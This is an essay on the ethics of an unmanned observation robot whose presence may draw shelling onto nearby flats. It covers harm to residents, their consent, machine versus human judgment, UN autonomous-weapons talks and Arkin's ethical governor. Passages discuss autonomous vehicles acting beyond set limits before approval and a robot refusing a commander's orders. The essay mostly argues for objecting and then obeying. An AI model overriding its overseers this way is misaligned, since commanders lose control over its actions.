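Most of the debate about soldiers concerns harm from their own weapons, but when a robot is beside the flats, the enemy might be the one who kills the residents. Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. The robot's owners do harm if its bullets hit residents, and allow harm if they could have warned residents about a shell that was coming anyway but did not.

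When a robot attracts a shell that harms civilians, its owners have enabled the harm by making it possible, or more likely, for someone else to do it. Similarly, a person who leaves a neighbour's gate open for a burglar enables a theft. Enabling harm is not clearly a case of either doing or allowing it, and philosophers disagree about whether it is nearly as bad as doing harm or closer to allowing it.

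McMahan's work suggests that the residents' claim might be weaker when the danger comes from enemy fire. He says that soldiers in wars of self-defence less often have to choose between endangering themselves and accidentally killing civilians than between endangering themselves and letting the enemy kill more civilians. In the second kind of case, he thinks civilians are entitled to less protection, because the constraint against killing doesn't apply. But he is thinking of attacks that soldiers fail to stop, whereas a robot that draws fire onto a quiet building has helped to cause the attack.

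Luban's argument is more useful here, because it depends on who creates a danger. He compares soldiers to people who blast rock or transport dangerous chemicals. If something goes wrong, even through no fault of their own, such people should take risks to control it rather than run away and leave bystanders to suffer. He cites *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which a judge held that someone who causes damage while managing his own affairs should bear it himself. An army that puts a military target beside a home creates a danger in much the same way.

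The analogy is imperfect because the enemy, unlike the chemicals, chooses to act. The owners could reasonably say that the enemy's decision to fire comes between their own act and the harm, and that the enemy has its own duties towards the residents.

This reply affects blame more than duty. Suppose a man who knows a gang wants to shoot him waits for his lift in a school playground. If a bullet hits a child, the gang are guilty of murder, but he should still have waited somewhere else. The gang's responsibility for the death doesn't automatically reduce his.

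Kasher and Yadlin hold that responsibility for harm to civilians falls first on whoever created the situation of risk. They mean fighters who operate close to their neighbours and, in Kasher and Yadlin's view, intend to endanger them. McMahan agrees that combatants who deliberately endanger noncombatants deserve most of the blame. The robot's owners deserve less blame because they have no such intention. But if responsibility depends partly on who created the risk, the owners also bear some when they create one carelessly.

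The enemy may also have acted lawfully, since the robot is normally a military objective. The robot's owners chose where to park it and could foresee the attack. That remains true even though they might argue, as McMahan would, that an attack in an unjust war is morally wrong even when it is lawful.

Enemy wrongdoing can weaken the duty to leave in one kind of case. Suppose the enemy threatens to shell any street where it sees a robot, hoping to rid the town of observers. If the army always withdrew the robot, the enemy would have a reason to repeat the threat in the next street, and the people there would lose their warnings too. The army could then defend keeping the robot in some places it would otherwise leave, on the grounds that this protects other civilians. The lives of the people in the threatened street would still count as much as before.

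Doing harm still seems somewhat worse than enabling it. If the robot must either fire a shot with a one in a thousand chance of killing a resident or stay silent and draw fire that carries the same risk, most people would think the shot worse. But the difference should be small, because the owners control where the robot stands and the residents can't do much about it.

If the robot withdraws and a shell that was coming anyway kills someone the robot would have warned, its owners have allowed that death by ending help that needed their continuing effort. Allowing a death in this way is usually less serious than attracting the shell, unless the residents had come to rely on the warnings. People who sleep upstairs because the robot is on watch need to be told that it is leaving.

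### When the residents benefit from the warnings

McMahan thinks it matters whether the residents put at risk also stand to gain from the mission. He calls noncombatants expected beneficiaries if military action lowers their overall risk, even though it exposes them to some new danger. In his example, a government plans to kill 50 of 100 prisoners, picked at random. Foreign troops can prevent this, but they must choose between a method that kills five of the prisoners as a side effect and one that kills five neutral bystanders. McMahan would choose the first, because it still raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, while the bystanders have nothing to gain.

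Suppose again that the robot can reach the other site safely, and that each resident has a 0.5% chance of being killed this month without any robot. The warnings lower that risk to 0.3%, and the fire the robot attracts raises it to 0.4%. The residents are still better off with the robot there, so making them bear the extra 0.1 percentage points is not unfair. If the attracted fire added 0.3 points instead, their risk would be 0.6%, and they would be bearing extra risk for other people's safety.

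This comparison does not justify placing the robot beside the flats. From the other site, its warnings might lower the risk only to 0.33%, but fire drawn by the robot might add just 0.02 percentage points, for a total of 0.35%. The residents are safer with the robot at either site, and safer still if it moves to the other one. An army cannot justify a danger it could avoid by pointing out that its help outweighs that danger.

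The flat residents' gain from the warnings matters more if the other site is near a farmhouse that the warnings don't reach. The farmhouse's occupants would be bystanders, bearing the risk of the robot's arrival without benefiting from it. McMahan would impose a risk on bystanders only if doing so significantly reduced the expected harm to innocent people overall. If moving the robot merely transferred the danger from the flats to the farmhouse, he would leave the robot near the flats, whose residents benefit from it.

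Some people in the flats may not benefit, because they can't hear the alarm or can't manage the stairs. They bear the same risk from the robot as their neighbours, and counting all 40 people together obscures who benefits. Arranging for a neighbour to carry them down could let them benefit too, and would be easier than moving the robot.

McMahan also says that people can count as beneficiaries if they expected to gain when a strategy began, even if their prospects later turn bad. Otherwise an army would have to abandon its strategy whenever that happened to someone. This reasoning applies better to a campaign than to a parked robot that can drive away.

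### When the residents belong to the enemy's side

Suppose now that the robot has crossed the front line and the people in the flats are enemy citizens. Many readers will feel that its owners owe them less than they would owe their own citizens.

Margalit and Walzer would say that civilians' nationality doesn't change how much risk they may be made to bear. Luban agrees about the minimum standard of care, though he would let soldiers take heroic extra risks for their own people. Kasher and Yadlin would put soldiers' safety ahead of civilians' in an area that the soldiers' state doesn't control, but this gives no priority to an unmanned robot. If losing the robot would mean sending a patrol, the disagreement would apply again, because protecting the robot would also protect soldiers.

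On McMahan's view, enemy civilians may have a stronger claim to protection than civilians on the robot's own side, because they usually gain nothing from its mission. He allows that some civilians might have contributed enough to an unjust war to be liable to certain harms, but a commander cannot tell from a thermal camera whether any of about 40 strangers has done so. Lazar (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent. By that standard, endangering people in a building known to be full of ordinary residents is especially hard to excuse.

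Nationality matters more for the duty to help. The political scientist Shlomo Avineri protested that no democracy would run the same risks to defend enemy civilians as to defend its own. Margalit and Walzer partly agreed, arguing that a state must protect its own civilians against any attack but foreign civilians only from risks it imposes itself. So an army might have no duty to station a warning robot beside enemy civilians' flats but still have a duty not to attract shells to them.

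Margalit and Walzer usually discuss an army that is attacking. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Menahem Yaari restated their view more broadly, applying it when an army's actions place civilians in harm's way. This broader version can cover a robot that only watches, because its presence can also endanger civilians.

The enemy may be reluctant to shell its own citizens, which would lower the risk to them. A commander can take this into account when estimating the risk, but placing the robot near residents for that reason would be using them as shields.

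### When the residents ask the robot to stay

If the residents ask the robot to stay, those who understand the danger and freely accept it have much weaker grounds for complaint. Their consent matters most when the benefit is uncertain. For example, the army may estimate that the robot's warnings barely outweigh the fire it attracts, while a resident who can't sleep without the warnings may value them more.

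But each person can accept a risk only for himself. If 31 of the 40 residents want the robot to stay, their votes do not remove the claims of the other nine, some of whom may be small children. The army must still justify the danger to those nine by what they stand to gain or by how many others keeping the robot there would save.

The request may also come from people with no decent alternative. If they can have only this robot or no warning at all, they may ask for the robot, even though a siren on the roof would protect them just as well without attracting fire. An army that could provide the siren should not treat their request as a free choice. Kasher and Yadlin similarly deny that soldiers' volunteering justifies every use an army might make of them.

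A request to stay doesn't oblige the army to keep the robot there either. The army may need it more urgently elsewhere. If the army moves the robot, it would owe the residents notice, and perhaps some substitute, because they have organised their lives around the army's promise.

### When the residents ask the robot to leave

Adults can refuse help. If the residents understand what they would lose and still want the robot gone, the army can no longer justify the danger to them as being for their own good. The warnings may still lower their risk, but the army should treat the residents much as it would treat bystanders.

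This gives the residents a strong claim but not a veto, because the nearby soldiers rely on the warnings too. If the site 300 metres away would serve those soldiers almost as well, the residents' request should be enough reason to move the robot. If no other site works and several soldiers would probably die without warning, the army might keep the robot where it is for a while. It would have to show that the risk to the residents was smaller than the risk to the soldiers, and keep looking for a way to end the risk to the residents.

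When the residents disagree, no position for the robot will satisfy everyone. Moving it would often be a fair compromise, since those who want warnings would still get most of them and those who fear the shells would avoid most of the danger. Before the link fails, the commander needs to find out what the residents want.

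## Should a machine make this judgment?

A commander can talk to the residents and pick a site before the robot sets out. Once a drone has found the robot and the link is down, software determines what the robot does next. The software may follow one fixed instruction, such as "stop if the signal fails", or it may compare the dangers at that moment and choose an option that no person chose in advance. Most of the argument about machine judgment concerns the second kind of software, but there is no sharp line between the two.

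*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compares two naval weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it, while an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has far more room to interpret its instructions. A robot ordered to "leave if a drone hovers overhead for two minutes" is close to the torpedo, but one ordered to "leave if staying becomes too dangerous for the residents" is closer to the vessel.

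### The case for the machine

Ronald Arkin's argument about self-preservation is part of a broader case he made in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). People under fire get frightened and angry, and some mistreat civilians as a result. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating noncombatants and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. He claims only that a robot might behave better than this, not that it would behave perfectly.

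He also expects machines to combine information from more sources than a person can, and faster, without discarding information as people sometimes do when it doesn't fit their expectations. The usual example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

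In "Out of the Loop" (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, argue that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful and that its legality depends on where and how forces use it. They doubt that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage by themselves, because that advantage depends on the commander's plans and can change during a battle. But people could set conservative limits on civilian harm beforehand and adjust them as the situation changes.

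Speed is probably the machine's biggest advantage beside the flats. The first shell may arrive minutes after the drone spots it, and an operator looking after several robots might not notice in time. Its calm matters less, because a frightened crew might drive off too early but might also move a target away from the residents.

Consistency can also be a drawback. If the software mistakes a blacked-out building for an empty one, every robot running it will repeat the mistake on every blacked-out street.

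### Can rules capture moral judgment?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that a machine should not make this judgment, because no list of rules can replace the practical wisdom people use to see what matters in a new situation. A machine that follows rules will therefore sometimes go wrong where a thoughtful person would not.

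One reply is that soldiers also make mistakes, so the machine only has to do better than they do. Designers can also train software on examples instead of writing out every rule, but someone still has to decide which examples show good choices. Purves and his co-authors accept that this first argument depends on what machines turn out to be capable of.

Their second argument applies even to a machine that always chooses correctly. Such a machine would not choose for the right reasons, they say, because it has no reasons at all. They compare it to a sociopath who joins the army because he wants to kill. He might kill only lawful targets, but many people would still be uneasy about sending him.

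The first argument still applies fully if the machine decides only whether to leave. A robot with a gun has a cautious default, which is to hold fire when in doubt. The observation robot has none, because a resident may die whether it stays or goes. Choosing well means judging how likely shelling is, how many people are at home, and how many of them could reach the cellar without a warning.

The second argument is much weaker here. People trust smoke alarms to protect them while they sleep, even though the alarms don't act for reasons. The residents need the robot to leave or stay at the right time, and they would gain nothing more if it felt compassion.

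### Who is answerable?

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who are surrendering. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned that the machine could act unpredictably, or the commander, who could not foresee or control what it did. He also argues that blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

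Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reply that a chain of human decisions always precedes a machine's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. That is true, but a chain of 12 people who each made a small contribution is close to what worries Sparrow. Another danger is the "moral crumple zone" that Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of, in which the operator, as the nearest person, becomes the scapegoat for a system that never gave him enough time or information to intervene.

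A better reply is that an army can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. A commander who sends a machine knowing that it may choose badly can answer for that risk, much as an artillery officer answers for shells that miss their targets. Sparrow thinks this comparison becomes less fair as machines become more autonomous. He has a point if the commander had no way of learning how the machine would behave, but then the commander is at fault for sending it.

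Sparrow is concerned with war crimes, but driving away from a block of flats is rarely a crime, whether a person or a machine decides to do it. Even a breach of Article 58 makes only the state responsible. So letting a machine decide to leave hardly widens the gap in criminal liability.

Finding out what happened is harder, though, than after a shooting, which leaves evidence such as a hole in a wall. If the robot drives off at 14:10 and a shell kills someone at 14:40, investigators must first learn that the robot had been there, and then why it left and whether it warned anyone. Its owners can make this possible by having it record what it detected and which limit it applied, and by naming the officer who approved the limit.

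### Do the residents deserve a human decision?

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues that taking a life without human judgment is arbitrary, even if the machine makes few mistakes. He compares killing in war with the power to punish in court, where the legal process requires people to consider the case.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey is concerned with what machines fail to understand. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he mentions children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A person could recognise that neither is an occasion to shoot, but a machine might detect only fighters and weapons.

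*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, covers autonomous weapons in policing as well as war. It argues that these weapons would violate human dignity, because machines cannot understand the value of a life and would reduce the people they target to data. It also argues that the weapons would threaten rights such as those to privacy, peaceful assembly and a remedy.

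In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who also opposes these weapons, advised critics not to rely too heavily on dignity, partly because other weapons violate it too. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference gives no thought to any particular person there. And if a machine really did kill half as many civilians by mistake, the people it spared would have a strong claim that armies should use it.

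Asaro's argument does not easily apply to a robot that only leaves, because the robot kills nobody by driving off and treats nobody as a target. The residents would complain that it abandoned them and that nobody considered whether they could manage without its warnings. A commander can address most of this complaint by consulting the residents beforehand and having the robot sound a final alert.

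Noel Sharkey's concern that machines cannot interpret people's intentions is more convincing. Suppose a woman on a balcony waves both arms at the camera. She may want the robot to go away, or she may be trying to show it that her neighbour is stuck on the stairs. A corporal would go and ask her, but software that classifies her as "civilian, upright, moving" would miss what she is trying to communicate.

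### How people judge human and machine choices

After a death in the flats, the army will have to explain the robot's choice to the survivors. Experiments suggest that people may judge such a choice differently from a soldier's. Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 participants in all, reported in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015). In the scenario, a runaway train in a mine threatened four people, and either a repairman or a repair robot could divert it towards one other person. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the man to sacrifice the one person, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing.

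*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys in which participants read about a drone strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would endanger a child, while cancelling would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human pilot, an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone.

About 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the artificial intelligence, but only 51% were comfortable making them about the drone. Among those comfortable judging the agent, more than 80% thought it should launch the strike, whether it was a human or a machine. Participants blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but this difference was smaller for the machines. The researchers' explanation is that people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command whose approval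 helps to justify the strike.

Cancelling the strike resembles withdrawing the robot, because both avoid one danger but leave people exposed to an enemy's attack. If people blame robots more for doing nothing, as the 2015 result suggests, they may judge a machine that froze beside the flats more harshly than a soldier who did the same.

But these were short stories read online by people with nothing at stake. The strike study's comparison also leaves out everyone who declined to judge the machine, including nearly half of those asked about the drone. These people may have been the most sceptical. Even a perfect survey would measure only whom people blame, and people can be wrong about that.

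### Three ways to divide the work

Van Diggelen and colleagues want humans to make every moral decision and leave machines the tasks that raise no moral issue, such as locomotion. But they define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including safety, and they count decisions not to act. Because the observation robot's presence can endanger civilians, deciding whether it moves or stays is a moral decision by that definition. An army therefore can't solve the problem by having a person control the weapons while software controls the robot's movement.

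**A human sets limits beforehand.** This gives people time to think, consult lawyers and ask the residents, but they must use older information. If 40 residents were counted at dawn, there may be 15 or 60 by noon. Hepworth and colleagues describe a proposal by Devitt (2023) that borrows from medicine, where patients can state in advance what treatment they want if they become unable to speak. In the running case, a commander could write: "If the link fails and a drone stays overhead for two minutes, warn the residents, wait one minute, then go to the second site."

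**The robot asks the commander when a limit is near.** The commander then has current information, if the robot sends enough of it. But if the question arrives ten seconds before the robot must act, the commander will probably approve whatever the software recommends and become the scapegoat that van Diggelen and colleagues worry about. It would be better for the robot to ask when the drone first appears. The robot also needs an instruction for what to do if nobody answers.

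**The robot acts alone when the link fails.** Hepworth and colleagues defend this arrangement. Under "meaningful human control", a person oversees a system and can intervene. They want to replace this with "meaningful human command", in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and the machine works out how to carry it out. Their example is a fictional medical evacuation that passes through all three arrangements in one journey.

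An unconscious soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences keep aircraft away. A self-driving ground vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify him and make a recommendation.

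Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down. This adds 2–3% to the journey, which is within the vehicle's authority, so it only reports the change. Then it meets a fallen tree. The detour would add 7%, so it messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour at once. While the vehicle is still on the detour, the commander receives the news, notes that it has exceeded its risk threshold for the sake of the mission, and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

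Hepworth and colleagues regard this as what a commander would expect of a good human subordinate. In this story they are right, because waiting beside a fallen tree could have killed the patient. But the commander's approval did not affect the decision, because the vehicle would already have been halfway round if the commander had disagreed. Approval afterwards is a review that can improve the next mission's orders, but it gives nobody control over the current mission.

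The invented case is also easy. All of the commander's aims favoured the hospital, the 5% figure triggered a report but did not forbid going further, and nobody lived along the detour. If the detour had passed an occupied school, the vehicle would have endangered children whom the commander had never considered, and his approval a few minutes later would not have helped them.

The observation robot is meant to warn the people nearby and to keep them from being shelled, but these purposes conflict because its presence can draw fire. It is therefore risky to let the robot relax its limits whenever it loses contact. It could reasonably relax limits on time, battery use or danger to itself, because its owners bear the consequences. It should still keep its minimum distance from inhabited homes, because that limit protects other people, who need the same protection when the radio fails.

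Hepworth and colleagues' assessment of machines is another reason for caution. In a table that draws on earlier work by Bunker, they rate machines as suited to accepting risk but only partly suited to following a commander's intent or using initiative, the abilities a robot needs most when it is alone. They also imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software learned. Soldiers might mistake this for loyalty. If a similar quirk kept the observation robot beside the flats, the residents might think it was guarding them.

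### When the robot refuses an order to stay

Suppose the robot's link to its commander works, the commander orders it to stay, and its software calculates that staying is too dangerous for the residents. Under customary law, soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders. An order to stay so that the residents shield the robot would be manifestly unlawful, but an order to hold a useful post near a home usually would not. A robot that had only a soldier's duty to disobey would therefore almost always stay.

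Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed a broader set of grounds for refusal in "Sorry, I Can't Do That" (2015). Their robot checks whether it knows how to do what the person asks, is able to do it, can do it now, and is obliged to by its role, and whether the action would break a norm. In a demonstration, a small humanoid robot on a table refused to walk forward because it would fall off the edge, but it walked after the person promised to catch it.

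This approach works well because the commander can supply a fact that the robot lacks. The commander might answer that the residents left an hour ago, or that a patrol is about to cross the street and needs ten more minutes of warning. The robot's refusal then causes a delay of only a few seconds.

A final refusal is more dangerous. A robot that refuses to fire generally leaves the residents no worse off than before, but if it refuses to stay, the residents and perhaps the patrol lose its warnings because of an estimate that may be wrong. In most cases the robot should object, ask the commander to confirm, record the exchange and obey.

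One good exception is when higher authority has set a minimum distance from inhabited buildings in the rules of engagement, and the commander may not loosen it. A robot that refuses to break this limit is enforcing a senior officer's order over a junior one's, so it has not put its own judgment above that of humans.

When the link is down, the robot has only the earlier order to guide it, so whoever gives that order should say whether it still applies if contact fails.

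### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty.

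On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Its chair described them in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. They include a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and measures on risk and accountability.

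States disagree about how much this requires. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged them to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia says each state should choose its own forms of control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegation denies that the text requires constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

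The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

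The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International, who more bluntly called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

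A strong treaty might not cover a robot whose software controls only its movement, and the ICRC's proposal might not either. A December 2025 draft by the expert group (CCW GGE, 2025) required users to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, all of which concern what the weapon strikes. Each army will probably keep deciding for itself who, or what, may order such a robot to leave.

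## How have rules of engagement been written into robot software?

A robot that may lose contact with its commander has to carry its rules in a form that software can check. The best-known attempt is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, software that checks a robot's lethal actions. Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated it in simulation in 2009 with support from the US Army Research Office.

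### The ethical governor

Arkin named the governor after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. If the software chooses a lethal action classed as unethical, the governor replaces it with the "null response", so the robot doesn't fire.

Each of the governor's rules is a short record. It contains the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its source (the law of war or the ROE), whether it is active on the current mission, a description for human readers, and a logical formula for the machine. For example, the formula that protects cultural property forbids the robot to attack when it has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

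Prohibitions can come from the law or from the ROE, but obligations come only from the ROE. The governor keeps the law in a long-term memory, which people can change only with a special "two-key" permission, and the ROE for the current operation in a short-term memory. This separation matches how the two relate legally, because a commander can add restrictions for one mission without changing those the law imposes. Another component, the responsibility advisor, explains the rules to the people in charge and requires them to accept responsibility before the mission, or before they override the governor.

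The governor does nothing to authorise an attack unless the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and somebody has assumed responsibility. It then goes through four checks in a fixed order:

1. **Identification.** The robot must be at least as certain of what the target is as a threshold set before the mission requires.
2. **Prohibitions.** If any active prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
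3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must require the attack. If none does, the governor blocks it.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor looks for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with a tolerable amount of collateral damage.

The third check differs from the way ROE usually work for soldiers. Most ROE define when a soldier may fire, and a soldier with permission can still decide not to. The governor classes every attack as either required or blocked, with no category for attacks that are permitted but optional. Anyone translating human ROE into its format would have to turn each permission into a requirement or leave it out.

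For the fourth check, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least "carnage", the prototype's term for estimated casualties and damage to buildings. It then compares the result with a table of how much collateral damage each level of military necessity can justify.

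| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the damage would be too great, the governor tests a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack. It stops at the first weapon that passes, so it finds the least harmful position for that weapon but not necessarily the least harmful weapon.

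Arkin's team described the table's values as purely hypothetical. A real table would need some limit even at level 5, because the proportionality rule makes no exception for very important targets. Even with better values, somebody would have to decide what "low" means and whether to rate a target 2 or 3.

### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor on a simulated aircraft armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The aircraft searched for enemy troops and vehicles, and its controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to block. The targets had a military necessity of 2, so the table allowed only low collateral damage.

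In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside an authorised attack zone and the software had identified them correctly. But it also classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack without assessing proportionality.

In the other, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a heavily populated apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applied at first, and a rule obliged the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The governor rejected bomb positions that would have damaged either building and selected one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi, which the table permitted.

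The governor required only that the apartment building lie outside the area of structural damage. In the prototype's sample figures, the bomb damages structures within 500 feet but can harm noncombatants within 2,000 feet. People in an undamaged building could therefore still be hurt, and they affected the governor's decision only through the casualty estimate, which depends on knowing how many people are at home.

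The two scenarios show that the program applies its rules in the intended order, but not that an aircraft could tell a funeral from any other gathering. The team made what they called a major assumption, that despite the confusion of battle, software would one day identify targets accurately and report how certain each identification was. The weapon statistics were also hypothetical.

### Doing nothing as the safe choice

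The governor checks only lethal actions, so the observation robot could drive to the flats and park beside them for a month, or park in a hospital courtyard, without triggering a check.

If the robot proposes shooting at the drone, the governor might block the shot because of the flats. In the prototype, a robot whose attack is blocked resumes its mission, which here is to watch from beside the flats. The robot would therefore stay where a shell aimed at it could hit the residents, even though its software had registered that people live within range of its own bullets.

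When the governor blocks an attack, it sends the planning software a message identifying the rule that blocked it, so that the robot or its commander can change the plan. A designer could use that message to make the robot move. But only a blocked attack produces the message, so an unarmed robot would never receive one, and neither would an armed robot that had no reason to shoot.

Adding "staying here" to the list of forbidden actions wouldn't help by itself, because the governor enforces a prohibition by replacing the forbidden action with nothing. This usually makes sense for a weapon, since a missile that isn't launched can't hit anyone. But a parked robot that does nothing stays where it is, so it would still break the new rule.

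Arkin's team designed the governor to restrain lethal force, so it can't fairly be faulted for not addressing the danger a robot's presence poses to civilians. But covering that danger would take more than new rules. The software would have to review the robot's position regularly, whether or not the robot was about to fire, and choose between positions as well as block actions.

### Two rules for presence

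Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In it, F(a) means that action a is forbidden and O(a) means that a is obligatory. With invented values for the distance and the warning time, a prohibition and an obligation that cover presence might look like this, where x is any site the robot could occupy:

- **Prohibition:** Seen AND HomeWithin150m(x) → F(remain at x). If the enemy has seen the robot, it must not remain within 150 metres of a home that may be occupied.
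- **Obligation:** RelyOnWarnings AND NOT Substitute → O(be where warning time is at least 60 seconds). If residents rely on the robot's warnings and have no substitute, it must be somewhere that gives them at least a minute's notice.

The prohibition implements part of Article 58(b), and the obligation implements part of Article 58(c). Until the drone arrives, the observation robot can obey both by staying beside the flats. Once the drone has seen the robot, the prohibition requires the robot to leave. If the site 300 metres away gives 70 seconds' notice and has no homes nearby, the robot can obey both rules by going there.

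Now suppose that a ridge blocks part of the view from that site and cuts the notice to 40 seconds.

| Option | Prohibition on remaining near homes | Obligation to give a minute's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stay beside the flats | Broken | Met |
| Move 300 metres | Met | Broken (40 seconds) |
| Withdraw | Met | Broken (no warning) |

No option satisfies both rules. If the software checks prohibitions first, as the governor does, it rules out staying. Both remaining options break the obligation, and the rules don't rank one above the other. The residents would strongly prefer one of them, since 40 seconds might be long enough to reach the cellar.

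A drafter could add an exception to either rule. If the obligation overrides the prohibition whenever the two conflict, the robot always stays, however likely a shell strike becomes. If the prohibition overrides the obligation, the robot may abandon people who badly need its warnings. It would be better to tell the robot to choose the site outside 150 metres from which it can give the most warning. It would then go to the site 300 metres away, which is probably right in this case. But this instruction determines which duty takes priority, so the commander should approve it knowingly instead of leaving it to a programmer.

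The conditions in the rules are also hard to establish. When the robot cannot tell whether a home is occupied, it should treat it as occupied, which is why the prohibition covers any home that *may* be occupied. It is harder to establish whether the robot has been seen, because the enemy may have spotted it without being detected, while a drone overhead may be looking at something else. If the software waits for confirmation, the robot may not move until the first shell has landed. If it responds to every possible sighting, the robot will move so often that it becomes easier to notice.

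### Ranking rules and proving the choice

When every option breaks some rule, software can rank the rules and break the least serious one. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built a program that chooses between plans this way. They verified that it picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

Formal verification checks mathematically whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The researchers used a form of it called model checking, in which a computer examines every state that a model of the program can reach, rather than only the cases a tester thought to try.

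Dennis, Fisher and the same two colleagues explain the method in an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, which cites the ethical governor as a precedent but changes what it does. Their program can choose an unethical plan when every alternative is at least as bad, rather than simply forbidding such plans. It first follows its normal procedures. If these fail, it requests other plans from a planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. It then compares the most serious concern that each plan violates and, if these are equally serious, how many concerns the plans violate at each level of seriousness.

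In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. If it goes straight on, it may hit a crewed aircraft, the worst outcome in the ranking. If it turns right, it may hit an airport worker. The program turns the uncrewed aircraft left, which may damage it and the runway lights.

The proof used a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head on and may keep coming whatever the uncrewed aircraft does. The model checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to verify each of four properties. Together, the four properties show that whenever the program chose a plan that violated some concern, every other plan it hadn't yet tried violated a concern at least as serious.

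This is better evidence than the governor's two demonstrations, because it covers every order in which the plans might succeed or fail in that scenario. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building ethical checks into the development of AI, credits this line of work with showing that a program selects the most ethical plan *according to a specified policy*. The proof doesn't show that the policy is good or that the labels are correct. In the experiments, Dennis and colleagues supplied the labels through simple stand-in planners written for each scenario. They also assumed that the aircraft operated only in civilian settings and that the designer knew every situation it could be in.

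For the flats, the method's result depends heavily on how the concerns are ranked. Suppose that attracting fire to homes has rank 2 and reducing the residents' warnings has rank 1, where a higher rank is worse. Staying violates only the concern about fire, and withdrawing violates only the concern about warnings. Moving 300 metres violates both a little, because the robot still draws some fire and gives slightly less warning.

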